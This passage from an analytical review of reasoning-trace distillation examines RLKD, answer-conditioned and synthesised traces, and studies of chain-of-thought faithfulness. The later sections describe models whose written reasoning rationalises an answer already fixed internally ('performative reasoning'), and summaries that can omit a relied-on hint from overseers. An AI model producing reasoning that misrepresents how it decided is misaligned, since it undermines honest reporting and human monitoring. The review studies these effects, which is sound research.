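Applied to the base model, RLKD roughly doubled the AIME score. It beat the Instruct model on AIME and GPQA but lost on MATH-500, where the Instruct model had an advantage because its SFT data included the benchmark's training set. Xu and colleagues stress that RLKD needed only about 0.1% as much data, but that figure excludes the 93,625 pairs used to build the converter. The Instruct model was also trained with a different recipe and without R1 traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the structure reward.

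The control for this question is GRPO from the same base model, on the same questions, with the structure reward removed. Xu and colleagues report that the structure reward improved accuracy during training compared with GRPO, but give no test scores for this control starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other groups have trained this base model with outcome rewards and no teacher. Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, taking one answer per problem. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), GRPO raised the score on the combined AIME 2024 and 2025 problems from 4.17% to 10.83%. The set-ups differ too much to rank these methods against RLKD, but doubling this base model's AIME score doesn't require a teacher's reasoning.

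Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also an awkward model for such a test because its scores can rise without better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that it solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with Qwen's standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. Removing the template thus raised the score by 18.4 points without any training, slightly more than RLKD's gain of 17.7. Two of RLKD's four rewards are for format, so some of RLKD's gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

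Training this model even with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). One explanation is that the model saw the test questions in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each question, and it completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500, 20% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* lists two other explanations and treats the question as open. Whichever is right, a gain on these benchmarks doesn't show that the content of the reward mattered.

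The rise in pass@64, from 13 problems solved to 21, is better evidence for RLKD. Ordinary RL doesn't usually widen the range of problems a model can solve, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the base model's abilities limit it. The structure reward may therefore have added something from the teacher. But the base model's own score rose from 30.0 to 43.3 between 32 and 64 attempts, so it might have kept catching up with more attempts.

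Xu and colleagues also cite multiple-attempt scores on GPQA, where pass@8 rose from 79.3 to 86.4. These scores are hard to interpret because each question has four options. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), which is higher than any model's score. On a test like this, a model can raise its pass@8 by varying its answers.

The results from the R1-distilled student are more useful because they include a GRPO control. On AIME, RLKD beat GRPO by 1.3 points, or about 25 of 1,920 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, since the models solve some problems every time and others never. But over 32 runs instead of 64, GRPO was ahead by 53.3 to 52.9. The rise in pass@64 from 83.3 to 86.7 represents one more problem solved out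 of 30.

RLKD beat GRPO by 3.0 points on GPQA and 1.4 on MATH-500. It came first on all three tests, so the structure reward plausibly gives a small benefit. However, Xu and colleagues compared several weights for that reward by their AIME 2024 scores, so AIME was not a fully independent test.

One result in their table is difficult to reconcile with their view that SFT leaves a student with little more than memorised paths. As *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains, the R1-distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model that RLKD took to 21.0. SFT alone took it to 52.4 and raised its pass@64 from 43.3 to 83.3. SFT used 250 times more training examples than RLKD used, so this doesn't show that it is the better method for a given amount of data. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes such gains to new knowledge,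 not new patterns of reasoning, but either way the student can solve problems that the base model could not solve in 64 attempts.

### The same 3,200 examples

Xu and colleagues compared SFT with RLKD by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same 3,200 examples, chosen as the least similar to the test questions. Over 100 training steps, RLKD's scores on AIME and GPQA rose while SFT's fell. They conclude that SFT tends to make a student memorise the teacher's reasoning paths.

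But the RLKD student, unlike the SFT student, also gets a reward for correct final answers and practises on its own attempts. Either difference could produce the opposite trends without any transfer of branches. Running GRPO on the same examples without the structure reward would separate these effects. So would SFT on the converted step lists, which would give the student the structure without RL.

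Training on a small number of long traces may also harm a small model. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters lost as much as 75% of their original performance after SFT on 8,000 long traces. Training on more traces often helped, but some of the smallest models had not recovered after 220,000. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students tend to gain more from short traces. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is larger than the models in *Through the Valley*, so this effect is only a possible explanation for the falling curve.

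SFT on small datasets does not always cause this decline. Xu and colleagues themselves cite large gains from SFT on 17,000 traces. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), SFT on a small number of examples beat RL on the same base model, and the student more often tried several approaches to a problem.

### Does RLKD restore variety?

The claim about branches depends most directly on the measure by which R1 varied its steps more than its SFT student did. To calculate it, Xu and colleagues converted each model's 16 attempts at each of 500 questions into steps, and turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each position in the list, they calculated

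D = 1 / (average cosine similarity between the 16 embeddings and their mean)

D is 1 if all 16 steps are the same and 4 if they are completely unrelated, with embeddings at right angles to each other. As RLKD training went on, the student's diversity score moved towards R1's.

The measure compares steps by position, which can make similar solutions look different. If one attempt begins by restating the question and another doesn't, every later step is misaligned, even when both solve the problem the same way. More importantly, the plot has no line for GRPO alone. Without that control, the structure reward is only one possible explanation for the increase in variety, and it isn't obvious why comparing a student with one teacher trace per question would make its attempts more varied.

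Research on other models suggests the opposite. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 solutions per problem from base models and from versions trained with SFT, RL or both. Their 7B models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1-distilled version. They grouped solutions with similar wording and counted the groups. SFT on teacher traces increased the number of distinct correct solutions, while RL reduced the number of distinct solutions, both correct and incorrect.

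These findings are compatible with the measurements by Xu and colleagues, because a student could be more varied than its base model and still less varied than R1. They also concern RL with ordinary rewards, and similarity of wording only roughly indicates whether two solutions reach the answer in the same way. But the findings weaken the general claim that SFT removes branches and RL restores them.

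The structure score, the diversity measure and the benchmarks all use text that the models wrote, and none of these experiments examines the teacher's internal computation. The experiments can show that a student's text has become more like R1's, or more often correct, but not that the student has acquired the process that determined R1's steps.

### Branching that students do inherit

A larger experiment compared what students learn from two teachers through SFT alone. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Both sets covered the same problems, and every trace reached the right answer. Average scores over five mathematics benchmarks were:

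| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Students trained on R1's text reached a lower training loss (about 0.2 to 0.3) than those trained on gpt-oss's text (0.6), but they did worse on the tests. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on output length closed the gap.

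To find out why, Li and colleagues had a language model label the steps in 100 traces from each teacher. Its labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea or route, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal with another without working out the first, with a probability of 0.53 compared with 0.34 for gpt-oss.

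The student models learned this pattern. On AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to move straight from one proposal to another after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss's. In one example, it repeatedly wrote "perhaps" and suggested a new approach without pursuing the last one. SFT can therefore pass on a pattern in how a teacher moves between sub-problems, which Xu and colleagues say token-level training cannot do.

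The two groups use "branch" differently, however. Li and colleagues count changes of direction within a single written trace, while Xu and colleagues mean options that the teacher could have taken but didn't write down. A student might change direction often but make the same changes in every attempt, so this result doesn't show whether SFT preserves variety between attempts.

R1's branching seems to be a poor example for students to copy. Li and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the steps in every trace and retrained the students. Those trained on gpt-oss traces got markedly worse, while those trained on R1 traces barely changed and sometimes improved, which suggests that many of R1's steps were unnecessary. The researchers then ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B scored 59.6% when trained on the half with the lowest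 share, 56.2% on the half with the highest, and 57.4% on the full set. Length doesn't explain the improvement, because removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the score to 54.5%.

This is a problem for RLKD, which treats similarity to R1 as a sign of success. A student that moves closer to R1's pattern of exploration may also acquire the part that wastes effort. But branching is probably not the only reason training on R1's traces worked less well. For Qwen3-8B, the best keyword filter recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points between the version trained on R1 traces and the one trained on gpt-oss traces. Li and colleagues also studied only two teachers, and only in mathematics, so the rest of the gap could come from other differences between the two sets of traces.

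## How are teacher traces made, and what is each kind a record of?

R1 and gpt-oss-120b are open models, so Li and colleagues could collect the exact text that each one wrote before its answer. Many other traces in training data are summaries or shortened versions written by a second model, or reasoning that a model wrote to go with an answer it already had.

A text can record how the teacher reached its answer only if the teacher wrote it on the way there, or if whoever wrote it worked from such a text. By that test, the common kinds differ a good deal:

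| Kind of trace | Who writes it | What the writer has to work from | What it could record at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | The teacher, before its answer | The question | The steps that produced the answer |
| Filtered raw | The teacher, before its answer | The question | The same, but only for attempts that ended well |
| Provider summary | Another model | The raw trace | What the raw trace contained |
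| Answer-conditioned rationale | The teacher or another model | The question and the right answer | How to argue for that answer |
| Compressed | Another model | The question, the raw trace and the answer | The parts of the raw trace that the compressor kept |
| Synthesised | A model trained for the purpose | The question and the teacher's answer | Nothing about how the teacher got there |

### Raw traces and filters

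A raw trace comes before the answer, so it could have helped produce that answer, though the network's answer is sometimes fixed long before the trace ends.

Developers rarely keep every trace. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used a typical method in *Compress-Distill*. They gave questions with known answers to Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, and kept only the traces with correct final answers. DeepSeek filtered for both correct answers and readability when it assembled the roughly 800,000 examples for R1's smaller student models.

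Filtering removes some traces without editing the rest, so each surviving trace is as faithful as before, but the collection changes. Griot and colleagues ended up with traces for 99% of the questions in an easy arithmetic set but only 68% of those in GPQA-Diamond. Anyone studying the teacher through such a collection would see too many easy questions and none of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

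### Hidden reasoning and summaries

Raw traces are easy to get from open models but mostly unavailable from the strongest closed ones. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open models to return the raw text, and says its own hosted models don't offer this for now. OpenAI's current guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, still describes reasoning tokens as internal, but developers can request a summary. The official reference recommends these summaries for "debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process", as quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

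In its mid-2026 documentation, Anthropic told developers that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought". They get a summary, and on many models they get no text at all unless they ask for it. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide *extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the thinking never receives the summary. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning.

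A summary of the raw trace can't have influenced the answer. It accurately records the teacher's process only if the raw trace did and the summariser kept the parts that mattered. Suppose a model relied on a note in the prompt reading "the answer is 408" and mentioned the note once in a long raw trace. The summary could easily omit that mention, so the record would be incomplete even though the raw trace was complete. Customers pay for the full reasoning, so they can tell from the bill roughly how much text they haven't seen, but not what was in it.

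Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully prevent outsiders from copying a model. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), students trained only on summaries from commercial models still picked up some of the ability. Researchers have also proposed altering the traces so that students learn less from them. If the alteration happens while the teacher is writing, the altered text still feeds into the answer and could be a fair record of how the altered teacher worked. Text that someone rewrites afterwards played no part in producing the answer. Readers usually can't tell which has happened.

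### Reasoning toward a known answer

Filtering leaves no traces for the questions the teacher got wrong, which are often the questions a developer most wants traces for. A popular remedy is to show the teacher the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The resulting trace can't record how the teacher found the answer, because the teacher was given it. This method deliberately produces post-hoc rationalisation, which is reasoning written to justify an answer that was already fixed.

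Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested what such text does to a student. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other added the right answer and asked for a trace that arrives at it. They sampled two traces per problem under each prompt, kept the first correct one, and used only the 935 problems for which both prompts had yielded a correct trace. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, with the same settings. The scores are averages over three training runs, in per cent:

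| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written toward the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own ordinary traces left that score unchanged, while training on traces written toward the answer lowered it by 16 points. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the student still scored 95.0 when Lee and colleagues cut the ordinary traces to the same length.

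Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems. This time the second prompt included a reference solution, and they kept a trace only if its code passed the tests. Students trained on traces from that prompt scored 63.6 on HumanEval+ and 58.8 on MBPP+, two coding benchmarks, while students trained on ordinary traces scored 72.8 and 68.3.

The two kinds of student did about equally well on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, which requires students to choose an answer rather than derive one. That explanation fits MMLU better than GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps of calculation.

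The wording of the request lowered MATH-500 scores far more than the sight of the answer did. When the teacher could still see the answer but was told to derive it first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral wordings reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7. Seeing the answer therefore accounts for about one point of the original loss, and the instruction to work toward it accounts for most of the rest.

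Traces written toward the answer also tend to state it early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47% of them, compared with 27% of ordinary traces. Lee and colleagues trained a student on only the 438 traces with early answers, and it scored 64.2 on MATH-500. They then deleted the line in each trace where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8, not far below the 94.0 from ordinary traces for the same problems.

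Lee and colleagues interpret the harmful traces as justification without any search. The deletion experiment suggests that the student's imitation of one bad habit is a more likely cause of the harm, because removing a single line shouldn't recover 83% of the loss if the whole text were empty justification. The student seems to learn to announce an answer early, which is useless when it doesn't have one. On new problems it did this 49% of the time, against 37% for the other student, and it failed to reach any answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4%.

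The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Across eight models trained on their own traces, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, though six of the eight figures come from a single training run each. When Qwen3-8B trained on traces from two models in other families, it lost 14.8 points with one and 10.2 with the other.

Showing the right answer to the model that writes the traces can also help. In *Beyond the Answer*, a rewriting model used the right answer to repair the student's failed drafts. Each question required combining facts from several of the passages supplied with it. Without the repairs, the student's score barely changed on the benchmark it had trained on (from 58.4% to 57.7%), but it fell from 68.6% to 62.6% on one related benchmark and from 63.3% to 57.6% on another.

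Two differences probably matter. The passages already contained the facts, so a repaired trace only had to connect them, whereas a competition problem requires finding a way to solve it. The rewriting model was also told to correct the draft against the passages, which is closer to the "derive it first" prompt than to the harmful one. The method then discarded repairs that didn't help a frozen copy of the student recover the answer.

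The same procedure works for wrong answers. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic errors for testing tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 school word problems with a wrong answer attached, and told it to write the work of a confident seventh-grader who had got that answer. In one problem, the right answer was 11 bracelets and the target was 22. Five traces that passed every filter reach 22 through different mistakes, such as dividing by the wrong kind of bead or doubling the result at the end, so they are unlikely to all show how the original 22 was reached.

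Many attempts were less convincing. One trace correctly solves a problem about plastic spoons, gets 10, and then subtracts 6 to reach the required 4, although there is no 6 in the problem. A language model judge had to give the lowest score to any trace that forced the answer in this way or contained broken logic. It gave 23.8% of the 26,584 traces the lowest score and 67.3% the highest. Claude could also reply "UNREACHABLE" if no single plausible mistake led to the target. Claude seems to have done this rarely, since twelve attempts at each of the 2,220 training examples would make 26,640.

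Ikram and colleagues also removed the end of each trace and had a small model continue it. Only 42.9% of the traces led to the intended wrong answer. That figure is probably too low, because the small model reached only 70.2% on the original student work, but many traces that looked natural still didn't lead to the intended answer. Claude was told to hide its search for a mistake, so these results don't measure how often models rationalise unprompted. They do mean that fluent steps ending in an answer are weak evidence that those steps produced it.

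### Compressed traces

Raw traces are long and expensive to train on, so some developers have another model shorten them. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B and a similar number from gpt-oss-120b. Two other models then rewrote each trace to keep its essential steps, which left 9% to 21% of the original length on average. These are the overall accuracies of students that trained on the Qwen traces, with all of their parameters adjusted:

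| Student | Raw traces | Compressed by Llama 3.3 70B | Compressed by Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |

Training on raw traces led to higher accuracy than training on compressed ones in every configuration, including those with the other teacher. Students trained on compressed traces kept between 89% and 96% of that accuracy, and their own reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. In mathematics, however, Llama 3.1 8B did better with compressed traces, because after training on raw ones it often reached the length limit before answering.

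A compressor could also corrupt a trace, for instance by merging two separate steps or inventing a number. Griot and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each compressed Qwen trace with its original. It rated 98% of them faithful, but only 90% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond. The most common faults included missing key steps and unsupported claims. On GSM8K, only about 86% of the compressed traces passed a separate check of whether they supported the right answer, even though the judge rated nearly all of them faithful.

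"Faithful" here means true to the raw text, not to the teacher's computation. The judge's instructions also allowed the loss of false starts and redundant exploration, so a compressed trace can get top marks without the search that Xiang and colleagues think a student needs to see. The accuracy gap is consistent with their view but doesn't prove it, because a shorter trace also gives the student less text to learn from. Cutting raw traces off at the same length usually did worse than rewriting them, so it does matter which parts are kept.

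### Traces written for another model's answer

A synthesised trace has the weakest connection to the teacher. In *TraceForge*, a Qwen model was trained on traces from its own model family, then wrote traces to go with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These traces can't be a record of Fable 5's process, because the Qwen model never had access to it.

The synthetic traces still look convincing. A judge model estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine Qwen reasoning. Real traces averaged 0.66 and synthetic ones 0.68, or 0.82 when a second model picked the best of four. Since the selected synthetic traces scored higher than the real ones, readers can't use this score to determine where a trace came from.

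Students also learned well from the synthetic traces. Two students trained on the same 5,000 coding examples with the same Fable 5 answers, differing only in the reasoning. The one with synthetic reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for the one with reasoning attributed to Fable 5. The HumanEval+ gap is six problems out of 164, from one training run each, and the second student's score ranged from 33.5% to 66.5% during training. The MBPP+ gap is more credible because the first student led at all five checkpoints.

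The "real" teacher traces in *TraceForge* were probably summaries, since the raw text is not accessible according to Anthropic's documentation, and *TraceForge* itself says that no provider supplies it. Its claim that the imitation traces beat the teacher's real reasoning is therefore doubtful. If the traces were summaries, imitation Qwen reasoning taught better than a summary of Fable 5's reasoning, and nobody has tested it against the reasoning itself.

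*TraceForge*'s traces helped, while those in the experiment by Lee and colleagues did harm, even though the writer knew the answer in both cases. One possible reason is that the *TraceForge* writer learned from ordinary traces, which mostly leave the answer until late, and so didn't learn to state it early. Another synthesis method did much worse than *TraceForge* when both wrote traces for the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ with the other method's traces and 59.2% with *TraceForge*'s. The other method's traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

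### What the answer filter misses

Nearly all of these methods rely on the same check, which is whether the final answer is right. Every harmful trace in the experiment by Lee and colleagues passed it. The filter can also let through bad reasoning from a teacher that never saw the answer, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose the teacher reasons soundly on a share p of questions and always gets those right. On the rest it reasons badly, but still hits the right answer with probability g. Then among the traces that survive the filter,

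share with bad reasoning = (1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g)

For a blind guess on a four-option question, g is about 0.25. If the teacher reasons soundly on 90% of questions, about 3% of the surviving traces are bad. That share rises to 20% if the teacher reasons soundly on half the questions, and to 37% if it does so on 30%. The filter works worst on hard questions with few possible answers. About 97% of the Qwen traces that Griot and colleagues collected are for multiple-choice questions.

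*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* measured the problem directly, using synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. A typical one gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and the organs in each animal, then asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The program checks that the trace defines its terms before using them, uses the right quantities in each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity the problem asks for.

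The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Within the model's training range, a right answer nearly always came with a valid trace. Beyond that range, the link weakened quickly, and training for twice as long didn't help.

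Most of the faults would be hard to spot. Among the invalid traces, 95% at 15 operations and 51% at 23 operations passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Usually a step used the wrong quantity. In the marsh problem, there are 21 manatees in each marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee, so a trace could add the manatees where it should add the glands and still get the right total.

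The exact rates shouldn't be applied to large teachers, because the model was tiny and the arithmetic wraps around at 23. With only 23 possible answers, lucky matches are common, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. I expect fewer bad traces to survive on problems with open-ended numerical answers. The trend with difficulty is more worrying, because developers often want traces for problems near the limit of what the teacher can do.

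Training the teacher doesn't necessarily make its traces a record of how it reached its answers either. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and the required format, without checking the content of its reasoning. Where someone can build a step-by-step checker, it would catch invalid traces, but it would still accept valid steps from a model that had simply recalled the answer.

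## Has the teacher settled on its answer before it finishes writing?

Interrupting a model partway through a trace and asking for its answer might reveal that it simply recalled that answer, which checking the trace's steps can't reveal. If the model would already give its final answer a tenth of the way through, the rest of the trace may have contributed nothing to that answer. Researchers use the term "performative reasoning" for text that reads as deliberation when the model has already settled on its answer internally.

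In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for performative reasoning in R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, the two teachers that Li and colleagues compared, so the results are directly relevant to text that people use to train students. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall.

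### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not that answer was right. They used three methods:

- **A probe.** This is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. It takes in the activations for every token so far, learns which ones to weight heavily, and gives each option a probability.
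- **Forced answering.** The researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters.
- **A monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and infers which option the writer is heading for. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question, and it can reply "N/A" if the text shows no leaning.

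Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the probe identified the final answer 88.0% of the time. A simpler probe, given the activations for only one token, was right 31.9% of the time, little better than guessing. The same probe design trained on random labels got 28.2%, so the classifier's flexibility alone doesn't explain the 88.0%.

If the probe and the forced answer are right at a point where the monitor is not, the model has an answer available that its text doesn't yet show. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate didn't change.

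### Easy questions and hard ones

To compare models and benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues calculated a performativity rate. They plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in every 5% of the trace:

performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose that over a whole trace the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, while the monitor's rises from 35% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the rate is 0.50. If both rise by the same amount, the rate is zero. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe:

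| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1 on MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1 on GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU-Redux, R1's answer was usually readable in its activations from the start but appeared in the text only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer became readable in the activations and the text at about the same pace, which Boppana and colleagues call genuine reasoning.

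The rate doesn't measure what share of a trace is performative, because it ignores any constant lead. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the monitor, which was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor more willing to guess might have picked up the answer sooner. The rate of 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b is a reason not to assume that traces on hard questions are free of performative text. The probe was trained on MMLU-Redux and transferred poorly to GPQA-Diamond for that model, but forced answering, which doesn't need a probe, still gave 0.185.

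The probe can also be used to decide when to stop writing. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. For R1, its results section gives savings of 68% and 50%, each with 97% of the original accuracy. The 50% saving on GPQA-Diamond seems inconsistent with a performativity rate of 0.012. One likely explanation is that the rate is calculated from curves averaged over questions. If the answer becomes available abruptly in each trace, but early in some and late in others, the average rises gradually and hides the early cases.

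Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Across four kinds of task, its answer changed in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. In about half the traces on multiple-choice questions, the model never changed the answer it gave without reasoning. These figures depend on how one treats brief flips, since the answer often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back.

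### Backtracking and "aha"

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that nothing inside R1 changes when it writes "aha". A probe can partly test this. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps where a model went back, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces did so.

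In those confident traces, 2.0% of the steps were turning points of this kind, compared with 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Turning points were therefore about half as common in confident traces, which is weaker evidence than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief would require. The comparison group also included any trace whose confidence was ever below 90%, even if the leading answer never changed.

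The results for individual steps were mixed. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the leading answer moved by 20 points from one step to the next. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after such a shift as in stretches without one, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, the wording that signals reconsideration seemed to come before the shift, and changing the window size or the threshold changed the results substantially. An "aha" is therefore weak evidence that the answer is unsettled somewhere in the trace, and it doesn't reliably show where.

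In some traces, the text and the probe's prediction change together. When R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, it first favored the option that would be correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option reached 90%. At step 38, the trace began discussing the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. At least for this trace, this is evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' view. It also shows that an answer can change after the probe reaches 90% confidence.

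### The sentence where the answer appears

If an answer does appear abruptly, it should be possible to find the sentence responsible. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in the answer it then gave after sentence i, and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

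i* = the sentence i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

A trace usually had one rise much larger than the others. In traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This gap matters because every trace has a largest rise, so a boundary would exist even if no rise stood out.

The study covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two mathematics benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. Gemma often reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often tried other answers with some confidence and dropped them. After it, the answer did not change, although sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the decision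 without affecting it.

They also found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty. This finding covers a different set of traces from the apparently conflicting one in *Reasoning Theater*, because they left out every trace for a question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the questions on which R1's reasoning looked most performative.

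To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 and had the model answer again:

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, text up to the boundary altered | Same answer, text after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary clearly did more damage, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps to catch the errors in, whereas they left the earlier text intact when altering the later text. The 72% also means that bad numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of traces, so the model was still using that text as input, even if the original version had only repeated a conclusion.

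Another indication is that the researchers could skip up to 55% of the reasoning, usually with a small loss of accuracy, by stopping when a trained probe detected the boundary. On ZebraLogic, however, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and only 6% of the tokens were saved. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have uses their method can't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

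### Choices made before the first word

Some of a model's decisions can be read from its activations before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They trained simple probes to predict this decision from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token, using the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

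They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen tool case above a randomly chosen case without a tool. Guessing gives 50%. The probes scored above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95% in three. Their accuracy dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and returned to nearly 100% by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time, so the decision may have changed in a fair number of cases.

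High scores here may partly reflect the prompts. When2Call includes requests with no tools attached, for example, and a probe that detected an empty list could predict the outcome without finding any decision. So Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. They took the average difference between activations in tool cases and in the other cases, then added it to the network or subtracted it as the model worked. This is called steering. Each figure below is the share of 100 test cases in which the strongest steering reversed the decision:

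| Model | Benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|---|
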